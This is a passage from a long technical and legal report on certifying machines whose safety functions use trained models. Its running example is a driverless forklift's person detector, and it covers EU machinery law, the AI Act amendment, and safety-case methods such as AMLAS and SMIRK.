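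New tables would lack the practical experience that supports the old ones, because no committee has a comparable record with trained person detectors. In its announcement of a talk on TS 22440 and the new IEC 61508, the certification company exida said the work was taking longer than expected and asked whether the proposed methods are suitable or whether crucial ones are still undiscovered.

The standards will most likely end up with a longer list of measures supported by some argument, whether or not they call it that. A table can require the forklift's developer to test the detector on pictures from real warehouses, but it can't settle in advance whether 20,000 pictures from two warehouses are enough for a third with different lighting and workers in white overalls, so the developer will have to justify that judgment.

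## European law on machines with learned safety functions

In Europe, the legal classification of the forklift's detector determines whether anyone outside the company reads that justification before the forklift goes on sale. Manufacturers can sell most machines after declaring for themselves that the machines meet the legal requirements. From 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the Machinery Directive, some machines with learned safety functions will need approval from an independent body before sale. It is unclear whether a forklift with a frozen model is one of them.

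### From requirements to CE marking

Conformity assessment is the procedure a manufacturer uses to establish that a machine meets the legal requirements. The new law, usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists these in an annex as essential health and safety requirements. As in the old directive, most of them are goals, and the one on errors in control logic specifies no failure rate or detection rate. If the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to reach a goal, the machine must come as close to it as possible.

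Harmonised standards supply the detail and give a presumption of conformity, but a manufacturer may use another solution if the technical file demonstrates compliance. A standard gives this presumption only if it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission keeps separate lists for the old directive and the new regulation, so a builder who relies on ISO 13849-1 has to check that it is on the new list. In April 2025, new citations of ISO and IEC standards were still uncertain because of copyright problems following a court judgment, according to the European Commission's minutes, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025).

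The manufacturer's route to the market depends on Annex I of the regulation, a list of products in two parts:

- If Annex I does not list the machine, the manufacturer assesses it alone. It compiles the technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. Lawyers call this procedure module A.
- If the machine is in Part B, the manufacturer may still use module A, but only by following harmonised standards that are specific to that kind of product and cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated to assess products.
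- If the machine is in Part A, the manufacturer always needs a notified body.

Hand-fed metal presses are in Part B if the tool can travel more than 6 mm and faster than 30 mm/s, so the builder of an ordinary press can avoid outside assessment only by following the standards completely. Protective devices that detect people are also in Part B. At the April 2025 meeting, the chairman of a standards committee asked whether manufacturers of Part B products would be excused from outside assessment if the standards came late, and the European Commission answered that this would not be legally possible.

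### The two entries on machine learning

Four of the six entries in Part A are mechanical products, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". One covers safety components that a supplier sells separately, and the other covers systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, and the manufacturer remains responsible for assessing the rest of the machine. If a truck manufacturer buys a detector that has already passed, the European Union does not expect the truck to need a second outside assessment just because it contains the detector.

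Manufacturers of Part A products can choose among three procedures. In EU type-examination (module B), a notified body studies the technical file and a specimen of the machine, and the manufacturer then makes sure production matches the approved type (module C). The other two are full quality assurance (module H) and unit verification (module G), the latter of which would suit a one-off machine.

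A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years. The manufacturer has to tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity and get additional approval for it. A retrained version of the detector would almost certainly need that approval. The certificate also comes up for review if the state of the art advances, so a detector approved in 2027 could lose its approval if much better ones become common.

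If the manufacturer has not applied a harmonised standard, the notified body must check directly whether the manufacturer's own solution meets the essential requirements. This will be the normal situation for some time for systems trained to detect people. In January 2025, the Commission asked the European standards organisations to cover AI safety features. Three months later, their rapporteur for machinery knew of no machinery committee working on AI specifically, and suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI for safety.

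### What goes into the technical file

The technical file has to specify how the manufacturer ensured conformity. For the forklift, the most important contents are:

- the risk assessment, with a list of the applicable requirements, the protective measures for each and any remaining risks
- the standards applied, and a description of any other specifications used instead
- the results of calculations, tests and inspections
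- the source code or programming logic of the safety software, for authorities that need it to check compliance
- where sensor data control safety-related operations, a description, "where appropriate", of the system's capabilities and limitations and of the data, development, testing and validation processes

The last item fits a camera-based detector well, but the item on source code does not. The regulation defines source code as text in a programming language that humans can understand. This covers the program that runs the model but not the millions of numbers in the model. An authority could probably still obtain those numbers under the manufacturer's general duty to hand over whatever is necessary to demonstrate conformity, but would learn little from reading them.

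These requirements do not amount to a safety case, because the manufacturer has to describe its measures, data and tests but does not have to explain why they are enough. The file could be complete without addressing whether test results from two warehouses hold in a third. For a driverless car, by contrast, the approval authority has to check that the manufacturer's argumentation is logical. A notified body examining a forklift may well ask for an argument, since it must judge whether the design is adequate and give detailed reasons if it refuses a certificate. But the regulation does not require it to ask, and no notified body is involved when a manufacturer uses module A.

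### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving", and people disagree about whether the term covers a frozen model like the forklift's detector.

On the narrow reading, "self-evolving" covers only models that keep learning in service. This is the more natural meaning, since a frozen model does not evolve. According to the recitals, the numbered reasons that introduce the law, the rules on outside assessment should not apply to software "incapable of learning or evolving". The safety requirements also refer to an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle and to a machine's "learning phase". If every trained model counted, the word "self-evolving" would add nothing to "machine learning approaches". *Control systems in the new regulation*, from the French engineering reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, accordingly treats machine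 learning and self-evolving behaviour as two separate properties.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, an AI system "may" be adaptive after deployment. The word "may" suggests that adaptiveness is optional, whereas the entries in the Machinery Regulation apply only to systems with self-evolving behaviour. Mücke and Hubert (2025) conclude that YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, lacks adaptiveness because its developers train it once, offline. Such a detector could therefore be an AI system under the AI Act without being self-evolving under the Machinery Regulation.

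Intertek (2025) defends the broad reading, in which the term covers any system whose behaviour came from training, including a frozen neural network. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business from this reading, and it does not name the experts whose interpretations it relies on. Even so, its main argument is a serious one, which is that the unpredictability regulators worry about comes from how a model is made, whether or not the model keeps learning.

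The recitals give this some support. In them, the European Union explains that self-evolving systems belong in Annex I because of characteristics such as "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen person detector depends on data and is opaque. The exclusion for software that cannot learn also continues with the words "and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which describes the control program of a press much better than a neural network. The frozen detector thus falls somewhere between the software the recital includes and the software it excludes.

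The narrow reading would also leave the two entries covering very little. The regulation forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, and few manufacturers could show that a person detector that retrains itself overnight meets this requirement. The law would then require outside assessment mainly for products that hardly anyone could sell, and might not require it for the trained detectors that manufacturers want to use.

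The narrow reading is somewhat stronger, but not certain enough to base a product strategy on. It fits the ordinary meaning of the word, and to reject it, a court would have to explain away the phrase "incapable of learning or evolving".

The European Commission has not finished its official guidance on AI safety functions. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a progress report last updated on 11 November 2026, the Commission has released four chapters of its official guide, on seating, vibration, overhead power lines, and cybersecurity and control systems. The editorial group had not fully agreed on the draft about AI safety functions and was still finishing the text on autonomous mobile machines. The finished guide will not be binding because, as the Commission told its expert group, only the Court of Justice can give binding interpretations.

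The two readings lead to different procedures for some products but not for others:

| Product | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner with conventional software, sold separately | Part B | Part B |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Part B | Part A: notified body |
| Frozen person detector, built into the forklift by its maker | Not listed: self-assessment | Part A: notified body for the detector |
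| Detector that keeps learning in service | Part A: notified body | Part A: notified body |

The dispute matters less than it seems for a frozen detector that a supplier sells separately. Even in Part B, the supplier could avoid a notified body only if harmonised standards for such devices covered all the relevant requirements, including those that are hard to meet with a trained model. The dispute matters most when the forklift's maker develops the detector itself. The regulation counts only separately sold parts as safety components, and Annex I does not list driverless forklifts, so on the narrow reading nobody outside the company has to examine the detector.

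### The amendment of July 2026

The AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws and that product requires third-party conformity assessment. Machinery law was originally in Section A of the Act's list of these laws, so the Act's requirements for high-risk systems would have applied directly to machines, alongside the Machinery Regulation.

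*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to Section B, where only a few articles of the AI Act apply. The Commission must now add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. They must provide a consistent level of protection and apply by 2 August 2028.

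In its analysis *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP expects that a manufacturer will in principle need one conformity assessment instead of two. It adds that the effect on safety will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

Until harmonised standards or common specifications on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, a manufacturer can get the presumption of conformity by following those written for the AI Act. This will probably be of limited use in early 2027. The presumption covers the machinery requirements "as regards high-risk AI systems", and the delegated acts have yet to add most of those requirements. The standards are also late, which the European Union gives as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. IBF Solutions lists some published standards that it expects manufacturers to use for the AI Act, but a published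 standard gives a presumption of conformity only once the Commission has cited it in the Official Journal.

The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. According to the recitals, the provider determines the intended purpose, and functions that serve only user assistance, performance, convenience or automation are not safety functions. The forklift's person detector clearly qualifies. A model that only steers the truck has no safety purpose, but it could qualify under the second condition if its malfunction could drive the truck into someone.

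The Machinery Regulation keeps its own definition of a safety component, which covers only parts sold separately. A detector that the manufacturer builds into its own truck is therefore a safety component under the AI Act but not under the Machinery Regulation.

Classification as high-risk still depends on whether the product requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector is not "self-evolving", a forklift with one built in does not require this assessment. The detector would then apparently not be high-risk, and the requirements due in 2028 would not apply to it. The meaning of "self-evolving", left undefined in 2023, therefore affects both which rules the detector has to meet and who checks it.

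### Does the amendment leave a gap?

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, set out the European Trade Union Confederation's objection. They imagine a forklift whose AI-controlled emergency brake fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver brakes just in time, but no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The AI Act would have imposed binding duties on such systems. For machinery, those duties now depend on future delegated acts, and nobody knows how completely the acts will include them.

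They argue that the AI Act's standards cannot fill the gap in the meantime, because a standard can set out how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. They also consider the move unnecessary, since the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate paperwork. They want the Commission to act well before the deadline and to publish a timetable.

According to the recitals to the amendment, applying both laws could lead to overlaps, and the European Union set the deadline of 2 August 2028 specifically to avoid a legal gap. The AI Act's high-risk rules will begin to apply to products that stayed in Section A on the same date, so machinery will get its rules no later than those products if the Commission meets the deadline.

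This answers the timing question well but incompletely. The same amendment postponed the high-risk rules for products, which had been due in August 2027, so workers will wait a year longer than the original law provided. There is also a new risk of further delay, because the rules for machinery now depend on the Commission finishing its work and on neither Parliament nor the Council objecting. Under Section A, they would have applied automatically on the set date.

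Ståhl and Romani overstate the gap when they write that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. From January 2027, the regulation will require outside assessment of self-evolving safety functions. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour will also have to be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. These data would help to investigate the near miss in their example, but only if the brake's model counts as self-evolving. The records are also only for showing a national authority that the machine conforms, so a safety representative in the warehouse could not demand them.

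This account of the machinery industry's position comes mainly from its critics. Ståhl and Romani report that parts of the industry lobbied persistently for simpler compliance, as part of a wider effort to make Europe more competitive. The concern about duplicate assessments is reasonable. At the meeting in April 2025, Ireland asked whether manufacturers would need two notified bodies, one for the machine and one for its AI, and the Commission could not yet answer. However, a single assessment would protect workers as well as two only if it checked everything that the two would have checked.

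### The forklift maker in early 2027

Suppose the manufacturer wants to start selling its driverless forklift in the EU in March 2027. It first has to decide what will stop the truck when a person is in its way. If a laser scanner does this and the camera only slows the truck early, the camera is an assistance system. According to DGUV, AI assistance systems support people but cannot count as a safety function. The manufacturer can then do its own assessment of the truck, if the scanner still protects people when the camera is wrong.

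If the camera has to stop the truck, the requirements for autonomous mobile machinery become harder to meet. Such a machine must work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, carry devices "intended to detect any human", animal or other obstacle nearby that could create a risk, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. In a warehouse where people walk freely, the manufacturer has to rely on detection. Where relevant, the truck also needs a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely and stop it, and it must not run while this function is inactive.

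The manufacturer then carries out the risk assessment, covering foreseeable misuse and any software updates it already plans. The instructions must specify the characteristics of the areas where the truck may travel and work. These could include the lighting and aisle layouts for which the manufacturer validated the detector.

The manufacturer then chooses a procedure. Under the narrow reading it may assess the truck itself, because it trained the detector itself and froze it. But if a court later adopted the broad reading, every truck sold this way would lack a mandatory assessment, and authorities could restrict sales or order a recall. The cautious choice is to apply for type-examination. This is formally odd, because the regulation prescribes module A for machines outside Annex I, but having a certificate that wasn't needed is a much smaller problem than lacking a required one. The manufacturer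 should apply early, because notified bodies have little experience with such detectors. In April 2025 they had only a working group on the subject.

The truck must log the versions of safety software installed after sale and keep each log for five years. On the broad reading, it also needs the one-year record of safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer would be wise to include this record anyway. Once the notified body has issued its certificate, the manufacturer signs the declaration, applies the CE marking and keeps the technical file for ten years. If the manufacturer later learns that the detector misses workers in white overalls, so that the truck does not conform, it must correct, withdraw or recall the trucks and immediately inform the national authorities of the risk.

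The AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply to the truck in March 2027, but a manufacturer that expects to sell the same model after August 2028 has good reason to start collecting the evidence now, particularly on its training data.

The manufacturer still has to convince the notified body that the detector is good enough. Taken literally, the rule that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations excludes any detector that sometimes misses a person in the truck's path. The manufacturer could try to show that the rest of the truck makes those misses harmless, or that the detector comes as close to the rule's goal as the state of the art allows. Either way, it needs an argument specific to this truck and this kind of warehouse, and neither the regulation nor any harmonised machinery standard gives guidance on writing one.

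## How to build a safety case for a machine with a learned component

The forklift's safety case needs a fairly ordinary argument for the controller and brakes, and a much less familiar one for the detector. Engineers have published examples of both kinds of argument, although the fullest example with a learned component is for a car.

### A stop command for mine haulers

Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues built their argument for mine haulers using a method they call SAMACS. One unit reports the position of every machine in the tunnel, and another reports which machines are in the zone that haulers and manned vehicles share. If a hauler comes dangerously close to a manned vehicle, a central safety controller sends a stop command, and a second controller on the hauler converts it into a brake signal. The two controllers exchange a regular heartbeat signal, so each can detect if the other stops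 sending it. The stop command has to reach PL d.

The method has six tasks:

1. Establish what the software is responsible for, using the system's safety requirements, its architecture and the limits of the machinery.
2. Set safety goals for the software.
3. Break each goal down into requirements.
4. Write the requirements as contracts.
5. Choose verification techniques that ISO 13849 accepts for the performance level.
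6. Carry out the verification and validation, and use the reports as evidence.

In the mine, the second task produces five goals. The software must be properly designed to issue the stop command, issue it fast enough, communicate safely with other components, and detect their failures. The fifth goal is that the developers followed the relevant process requirements of ISO 13849. Compliance with the prescribed process is one branch of the argument, whereas an ordinary compliance file would rely mainly on it.

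A contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. For example, if at least one hauler and one manned vehicle are in the zone, the software must monitor the distance between them. Another contract is meant to guarantee a stop command when that distance falls below a safe minimum, but the published formula has the inequality reversed, so it requires a stop when the vehicles are far apart. The developers plan to check the software with a model checker, a program that works through every state a design can reach, but this check could pass software that satisfies the wrong formula. The safety argument also includes human review of each contract, which could catch the mistake.

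Castellanos-Ardila and colleagues specify the evidence for each branch (expert reviews, simulation and model checking) but report no measured results, such as stopping times. They still planned to try the method on more cases and to get feedback from practitioners and safety assessors. They also assume that nobody is on foot in the zone, whereas the forklift needs a detector because there are people on foot around it. The forklift's builder could still reuse much of their structure for the controller and brakes.

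### Arguing for a learned model

For the detector, Adler and Klaes propose an argument that starts before anyone trains a model. The builder has to show that:

1. conventional software could hardly do the job, so the design avoids learned models as far as is reasonably practicable
2. the rest of the machine limits the consequences of the model's errors as far as is reasonably practicable, for example with plausibility checks
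3. each remaining model is sufficiently safe.

They split the last claim into two parts. The first is that the developers have made dangerous errors as improbable as is reasonably practicable, and the second is that the remaining probability meets a target. Both are needed. If developers only had to meet the target, they could stop improving the model once they reached it, even if an easy change would halve the misses. If they only had to do what is reasonably practicable, they could justify a detector that is far too unreliable because no one can make a better one.

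Showing that the errors have been reduced and establishing how many remain require different evidence. Work on specification, construction, analysis and operation can reduce the errors. To establish how many remain, the builder needs a clear specification, sound tests and observations from operation. Each of these activities uses its own data, so the builder also has to argue that the data are good enough for the purpose.

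Work elsewhere in robotics supports the second step. For a robot in a nuclear plant, *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) recommends confining the safety claims to the autonomous parts, using proven technology, and adding hardware that compensates for software errors.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a more detailed method from the University of York. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages. Each stage ends with a GSN pattern, a ready-made piece of argument with blanks for the details of the system. The paper illustrates the method with the stop-sign detector also used as the example for ISO/PAS 8800.

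1. Scoping. Safety engineers and developers describe the component, the system around it and its environment. They then set safety requirements that would apply whatever technology the component used, such as the share of frames in which it must find a stop sign.
2. Requirements for the model. The developers translate these into something they can measure on a model. In the example, its mean average precision must be at least 0.90, and must stay there across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.
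3. Data. The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. The developers divide them into one set for development, one for internal tests and one for verification.
4. Learning. The developers train many candidate models, choose one and record the reasons for each decision in a log.
5. Verification. People who did not develop the model test it on data the developers have not used.
6. Deployment. The team tests the model on the real hardware and in the complete system, and sets up monitoring.

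The translation in the second stage can easily go wrong. Mean average precision combines several kinds of error in one number, and a model can have misses despite a perfect score, as with the factory robot's detector. Paterson and colleagues therefore expect developers to show that a model that scores 0.90 also meets the original requirements for the vehicle.

In the third stage, the data needed grows quickly with the number of conditions. The six conditions in the example have three or four settings each, which gives 1,728 combinations, and the data should include every combination that can occur. When the developers find too few pictures with heavy rain, they add synthetic ones. They also have to remove signs that British roads do not have, because their pictures come from Germany.

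Verification data don't have to be balanced, and should contain more of the difficult but realistic cases than the vehicle would normally meet. Developers can sometimes also prove mathematically that small disturbances to a picture will not change the result, but the methods cannot yet handle many of the large networks that industry uses.

In the last stage, the car's computer may need a compressed version of the model with less precise numbers, so the team has to repeat the tests on that version. Monitoring is then used to check both whether the model still meets its requirements and whether those requirements are still the right ones. When hospitals began using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, they discovered that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard the design analysis had missed. That system's team had to go back to its original hazard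 analysis.

AMLAS mainly suits models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, like the forklift's detector. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) argues that existing methods, including AMLAS, do not suit cars that take instructions from their users, because the instructions create new hazards.

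### Which method to use

AMLAS describes in detail what a team should produce, but takes the decision to use a learned model as given. Adler and Klaes require the builder to justify that decision.

The methods also handle the word "sufficient" differently. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) reports that AMLAS breaks a claim of sufficient safety down into claims about sufficiently good data and a sufficiently correct model. A reviewer cannot judge these claims separately, because whether 20,000 pictures are enough depends on how well the model has learned from them. A target failure probability gives the reviewer a firmer standard to compare the evidence with. Adler co-wrote this criticism and helped develop the rival structure, but the criticism is sound. Checking a numerical target still requires test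 pictures that resemble the workplace.

In 2022, Adler and Klaes were still examining whether their structure could count as one way of applying AMLAS. A forklift builder can combine the two without waiting for the answer, using Adler and Klaes's first two steps and numerical target for the top of the argument and AMLAS for the supporting evidence about the model.

### SMIRK, a complete example

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published its code, its data and the whole safety case for its learned component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They followed AMLAS, which others had developed.

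When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a trained detector checks the camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second model, the filter, checks whether that part of the picture resembles the training data. The filter is meant to stop the car from braking for a traffic cone. The car brakes only if both models and a few simple rules agree.

Borg and colleagues limited their safety case to easy conditions. The car drives on a rural road in clear daylight at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright. A forklift builder could not exclude people who crouch. Even for these conditions, the safety case draws on 34 documents, data sets and other items.

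The simulator produced 616 scenes with each of eight pedestrian figures, and another 100 scenes with plain shapes such as cones. The team trained the detector on three figures, used two more for internal tests and kept the last three (a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker) for verification. This made the final test harder than it would have been with new pictures of the training figures.

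The table gives the main verification results.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

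Borg and colleagues' conclusion that the system meets every requirement holds only with the looser limit in the last row. Neither version passes under the limit as they first wrote it, because the detector alone produces too many false detections and the version with the filter misses pedestrians in too many runs of frames.

The filter reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but raised missed pedestrians from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres of the car, and 2,546 of the 2,762 involved the construction worker. The human figures in the filter's training data wore casual and business clothes, so it probably did not recognise him as a person in his work clothes. On the forklift, a filter that rejects unfamiliar pictures may reject the people the truck has to stop for, so an unfamiliar picture should instead make the truck slow down or stop.

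The team then tested the complete system in 25 scenes with a pedestrian. The car braked at the first opportunity every time but still hit the pedestrian twice. In one collision, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hardly slowed before the impact. No detector could have prevented that collision, so a safety case also has to cover stopping distances and how people behave.

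The structure of the case and the separation of the figures would transfer well to a forklift, but the numbers themselves would not, because the simulator contains only what someone has put there, while a warehouse has coats on hooks, posters and half-hidden legs.

### Examples from machinery

Wolny and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had published a detailed safety case for AI in machinery. They proposed that the field develop one openly, so that anyone could criticize its arguments and suggest better ones. They were looking for a suitable autonomous machine.

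*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) summarises ASUMI, an underground mining project that collected part of the evidence for a safety case through hazard analysis, laboratory tests and simulation. The project still needs stronger evidence that its system works in harsh conditions underground, which is a large gap because the machine has to work in those conditions.

*Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (Adam, Ye and colleagues, 2025) models a farm robot, its sensors and the people nearby as three linked state machines. A program then calculates how much a better person detector or a better warning system would reduce the risk. A forklift builder could use such a model early on to decide how to limit the consequences of missed detections, although the result depends on the probabilities the builder puts in.

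### Three companies, one argument

The forklift's builder may buy the detector from a supplier and sell the forklift to a warehouse operator, and none of the three companies knows enough to write the whole case. Adler and Klaes suggest a modular case, in which each company argues for its own part and lists the assumptions that the others must satisfy.

| Company | What it claims | What it needs from others |
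|---|---|---|
| Detector supplier | The detector reports people in time | The builder mounts the camera at the tested height, and the lighting and clothing resemble those in the tests |
| Truck builder | The truck is safe enough for its intended use | The operator keeps to the stated lighting, clothing and aisle layouts |
| Warehouse operator | The truck is safe enough in this warehouse | The builder reports changes to the truck or the detector |

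Adler and Klaes describe the Digital Dependability Identity, a machine-readable format that links a component's safety case to its hazard analysis, architecture and failure models. A builder could use it to check that one module's guarantees meet the next module's requirements. Suppliers may want to keep how their modules work secret, which makes it harder for others to find flaws.

A German application rule for autonomous systems, VDE-AR-E 2842-61, already builds on safety cases for such machines and covers systems within the scope of European machinery law. It calls for a "trustworthiness assurance case", which can cover other properties as well as safety. According to Wolny and colleagues, this case addresses safety at three levels, those of the whole system, the product and its control functions. For the forklift, these would roughly be the warehouse, the truck and the stopping function.

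### The forklift's safety case

Suppose the builder still wants to shorten the laser scanner's zone from 4 metres to 1 metre when the detector finds nobody, but now only on a few stretches where boxes stick out into the aisle. The builder marks these stretches on the truck's map. Everywhere else, the scanner protects people without help from the detector. The figures below are invented, except those from earlier calculations.

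The top claim is that the truck fails to stop for a person in its path no more than once in a million hours, the highest dangerous failure rate allowed for performance level (PL) d. The builder counts failures to detect a person as dangerous failures, which is stricter than the usual reading of probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH).

The claim holds only in the operational design domain. For this truck, that means a dry, level indoor floor, speeds up to 3 m/s, lighting between 150 and 1,000 lux, and trained staff wearing types of clothing the supplier has tested. The domain includes people standing, walking, crouching or lying on the floor.

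The builder then has to show that the truck needs the model. The obvious alternative is to drive at 1.2 m/s on the marked stretches. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 2 m/s², the truck would stop in 0.96 metres, within the scanner's shortened zone. A 30-metre stretch would take 25 seconds instead of 10. Many reviewers would tell the builder to slow the truck down, and they would usually be right. But suppose that queues form behind the slow trucks and drivers of manned forklifts overtake them dangerously, so the reviewer agrees to consider the model.

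The builder then considers the consequences of the model's errors. If the detector misses someone on a marked stretch, the shortened zone gives no protection at 3 m/s. The builder can still limit how often the truck depends on the model. The truck meets a person once an hour, and 5% of these encounters happen on marked stretches, so it relies on the detector 0.05 times an hour. The zone also returns to 4 metres if the camera goes dark or the light leaves the permitted range.

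For the hardware, the builder can use ISO 13849 in the ordinary way. The scanner, camera unit, controller and brake circuit each have a PFH of 4.29 × 10⁻⁸, which adds up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. The validation report supplies the stopping distances and fault tests. The rest of the permitted rate is available for missed people:

(10⁻⁶ − 1.7 × 10⁻⁷) / 0.05 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter

The detector may therefore miss at most one person in about 60,000 encounters. If the truck relied on it everywhere, the limit would be 20 times stricter.

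The supplier provides the evidence for the detector by following AMLAS. It trains the detector on pictures from several warehouses and reserves all pictures of certain other warehouses and groups of people for the final test. The test set has extra pictures of crouching workers, white overalls and people half hidden by boxes. The supplier also stages 3,000 encounters, and the detector misses nobody. This shows with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000, which is not enough to show that it meets the limit of one in 60,000.

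| Claim | Main evidence | How well supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The truck needs the model on the marked stretches | Comparison with slower driving | Open to dispute |
| No more than 5% of encounters depend on the model | Route map, controller tests, records of encounters | Well |
| The hardware fails dangerously at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour | ISO 13849 calculation and validation report | Well |
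| The detector misses at most one person in 60,000 encounters | AMLAS documents and staged encounters | Not yet: the weakest step |
| Lighting and clothing stay within the tested range | Light sensor, operator's rules, spot checks | Fairly well |

### Testing the weakest step

The case does not yet justify letting the detector shorten the scanner's zone. Wolny and colleagues describe introducing a product in steps and giving it more freedom as field data strengthen the argument. The builder could first sell the truck with the slow speed on marked stretches and run the detector without letting it influence the truck. Someone would then check the recordings from each encounter to see whether the detector would have reported the person.

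About 180,000 encounters without a miss would support the limit with 95% confidence. A hundred trucks working 16 hours a day would record that many in just under four months. But only 80 of their 1,600 daily encounters take place on marked stretches, and collecting 180,000 there would take more than six years, so the builder will be tempted to count encounters elsewhere too.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest testing an argument by building a counter-case against it. Here, the counter-case would be that people on the marked stretches are harder to see, because the boxes that stick out into the aisle also hide people. SMIRK's results support this worry. Before the filter was added, its detector missed 16% of pedestrians cut off by the edge of the picture, compared with about 2% overall. Encounters in an open aisle are therefore a poor substitute for encounters on a marked stretch. The builder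 would have to stage many more encounters beside boxes, or accept the slow speed there permanently.

### Indicators and thresholds

Even a well-supported claim can become false after the truck enters service. Adler and Klaes propose attaching safety performance indicators to the claims and assumptions in the case. A count of accidents would reveal a problem only after someone was hurt, and would not show which assumption had failed. For a fleet of 100 trucks, the builder might use the following indicators:

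| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector rarely misses people | People whom the scanner finds away from the marked stretches but the detector does not | 3 in a month | Stop shortening the zone in the whole fleet |
| The detector works on marked stretches | The scanner stops for a person whom the detector has missed | 1 | The same, and investigate at once |
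| Few encounters depend on the model | Share of encounters on marked stretches | More than 5% | Remove stretches from the map |
| Staff wear tested clothing | Untested clothing in a weekly sample of pictures | 1 type | Keep the 4-metre zone until the supplier has tested it |
| The lamps are bright enough | Light sensor on the truck | Below 150 lux | Return to the 4-metre zone automatically |
| The brakes work as calculated | Monthly stopping test from 3 m/s | More than 3.75 m | Take the truck out of service |

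The first threshold is based on the fleet's roughly 45,600 encounters a month away from the marked stretches. At the permitted rate, these would produce an average of 0.76 misses a month, and three or more in only about 4% of months. Three misses in a month are therefore a good reason to doubt the claim. This indicator works because the scanner finds people independently of the camera, but someone still has to look at the pictures to tell people from boxes.

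### After retraining

Suppose the first indicator reaches its threshold because the detector has missed three workers in white overalls. The fleet goes back to the slow speed on marked stretches, and the supplier retrains the model with more pictures of white clothing.

The supplier can keep the hardware calculation, the stopping distances and the comparison with slower driving, because they do not depend on the model's parameters. It has to redo the argument about data, training, verification and deployment. If it has added the three failures to the training data, it also needs new pictures of white overalls for the test. Otherwise, a good result might only show that the model has learned to detect those three workers.

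Under the rules Eide and Holt (2026) propose in *ARC-2*, measurements made before an update no longer count towards the system's approval, but every confirmed failure becomes a compulsory test for the new version. A separate rule covers changes in the surroundings, such as new lamps. The builder must then repeat the assessment or redefine the permitted conditions, even though the model is the same. The document is a company's draft and no trial supports it, but both rules are sensible.

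The recordings can save much of the work, because the supplier can run the new model on the 180,000 recorded encounters as long as the camera is unchanged and none of the recordings were used for training. The comparison should list every person the old model found and the new one misses, because a model that is better on average can still have a new weakness. The recordings become less useful each time they are reused. If the supplier keeps adjusting the model until it passes, the recordings have in effect become training data, and the supplier needs new ones from the trucks.

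Before the new version goes into use, the builder updates the case, repeats the tests on the truck's own computer and confirms that every truck has received the right version. The reviewer then has to read the changed parts and decide again whether the evidence is enough.

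## Should machinery standards require a safety case for learned safety functions?

An ordinary press can do without a safety case, because the existing standards serve it well. The proposal worth considering covers machines like the forklift, where a learned component decides whether the machine stops for a person. Adler and Klaes want standards and regulation to include assurance cases for such machines. With some steps filled in, the argument for a requirement has five premises:

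1. The implicit argument behind ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 does not hold when a learned component performs a safety function.
2. No committee can yet write a table of measures whose effectiveness for such components is known.
3. An explicit argument exposes gaps that a compliance file can hide.
4. Reviewers can tell a good argument from a bad one.
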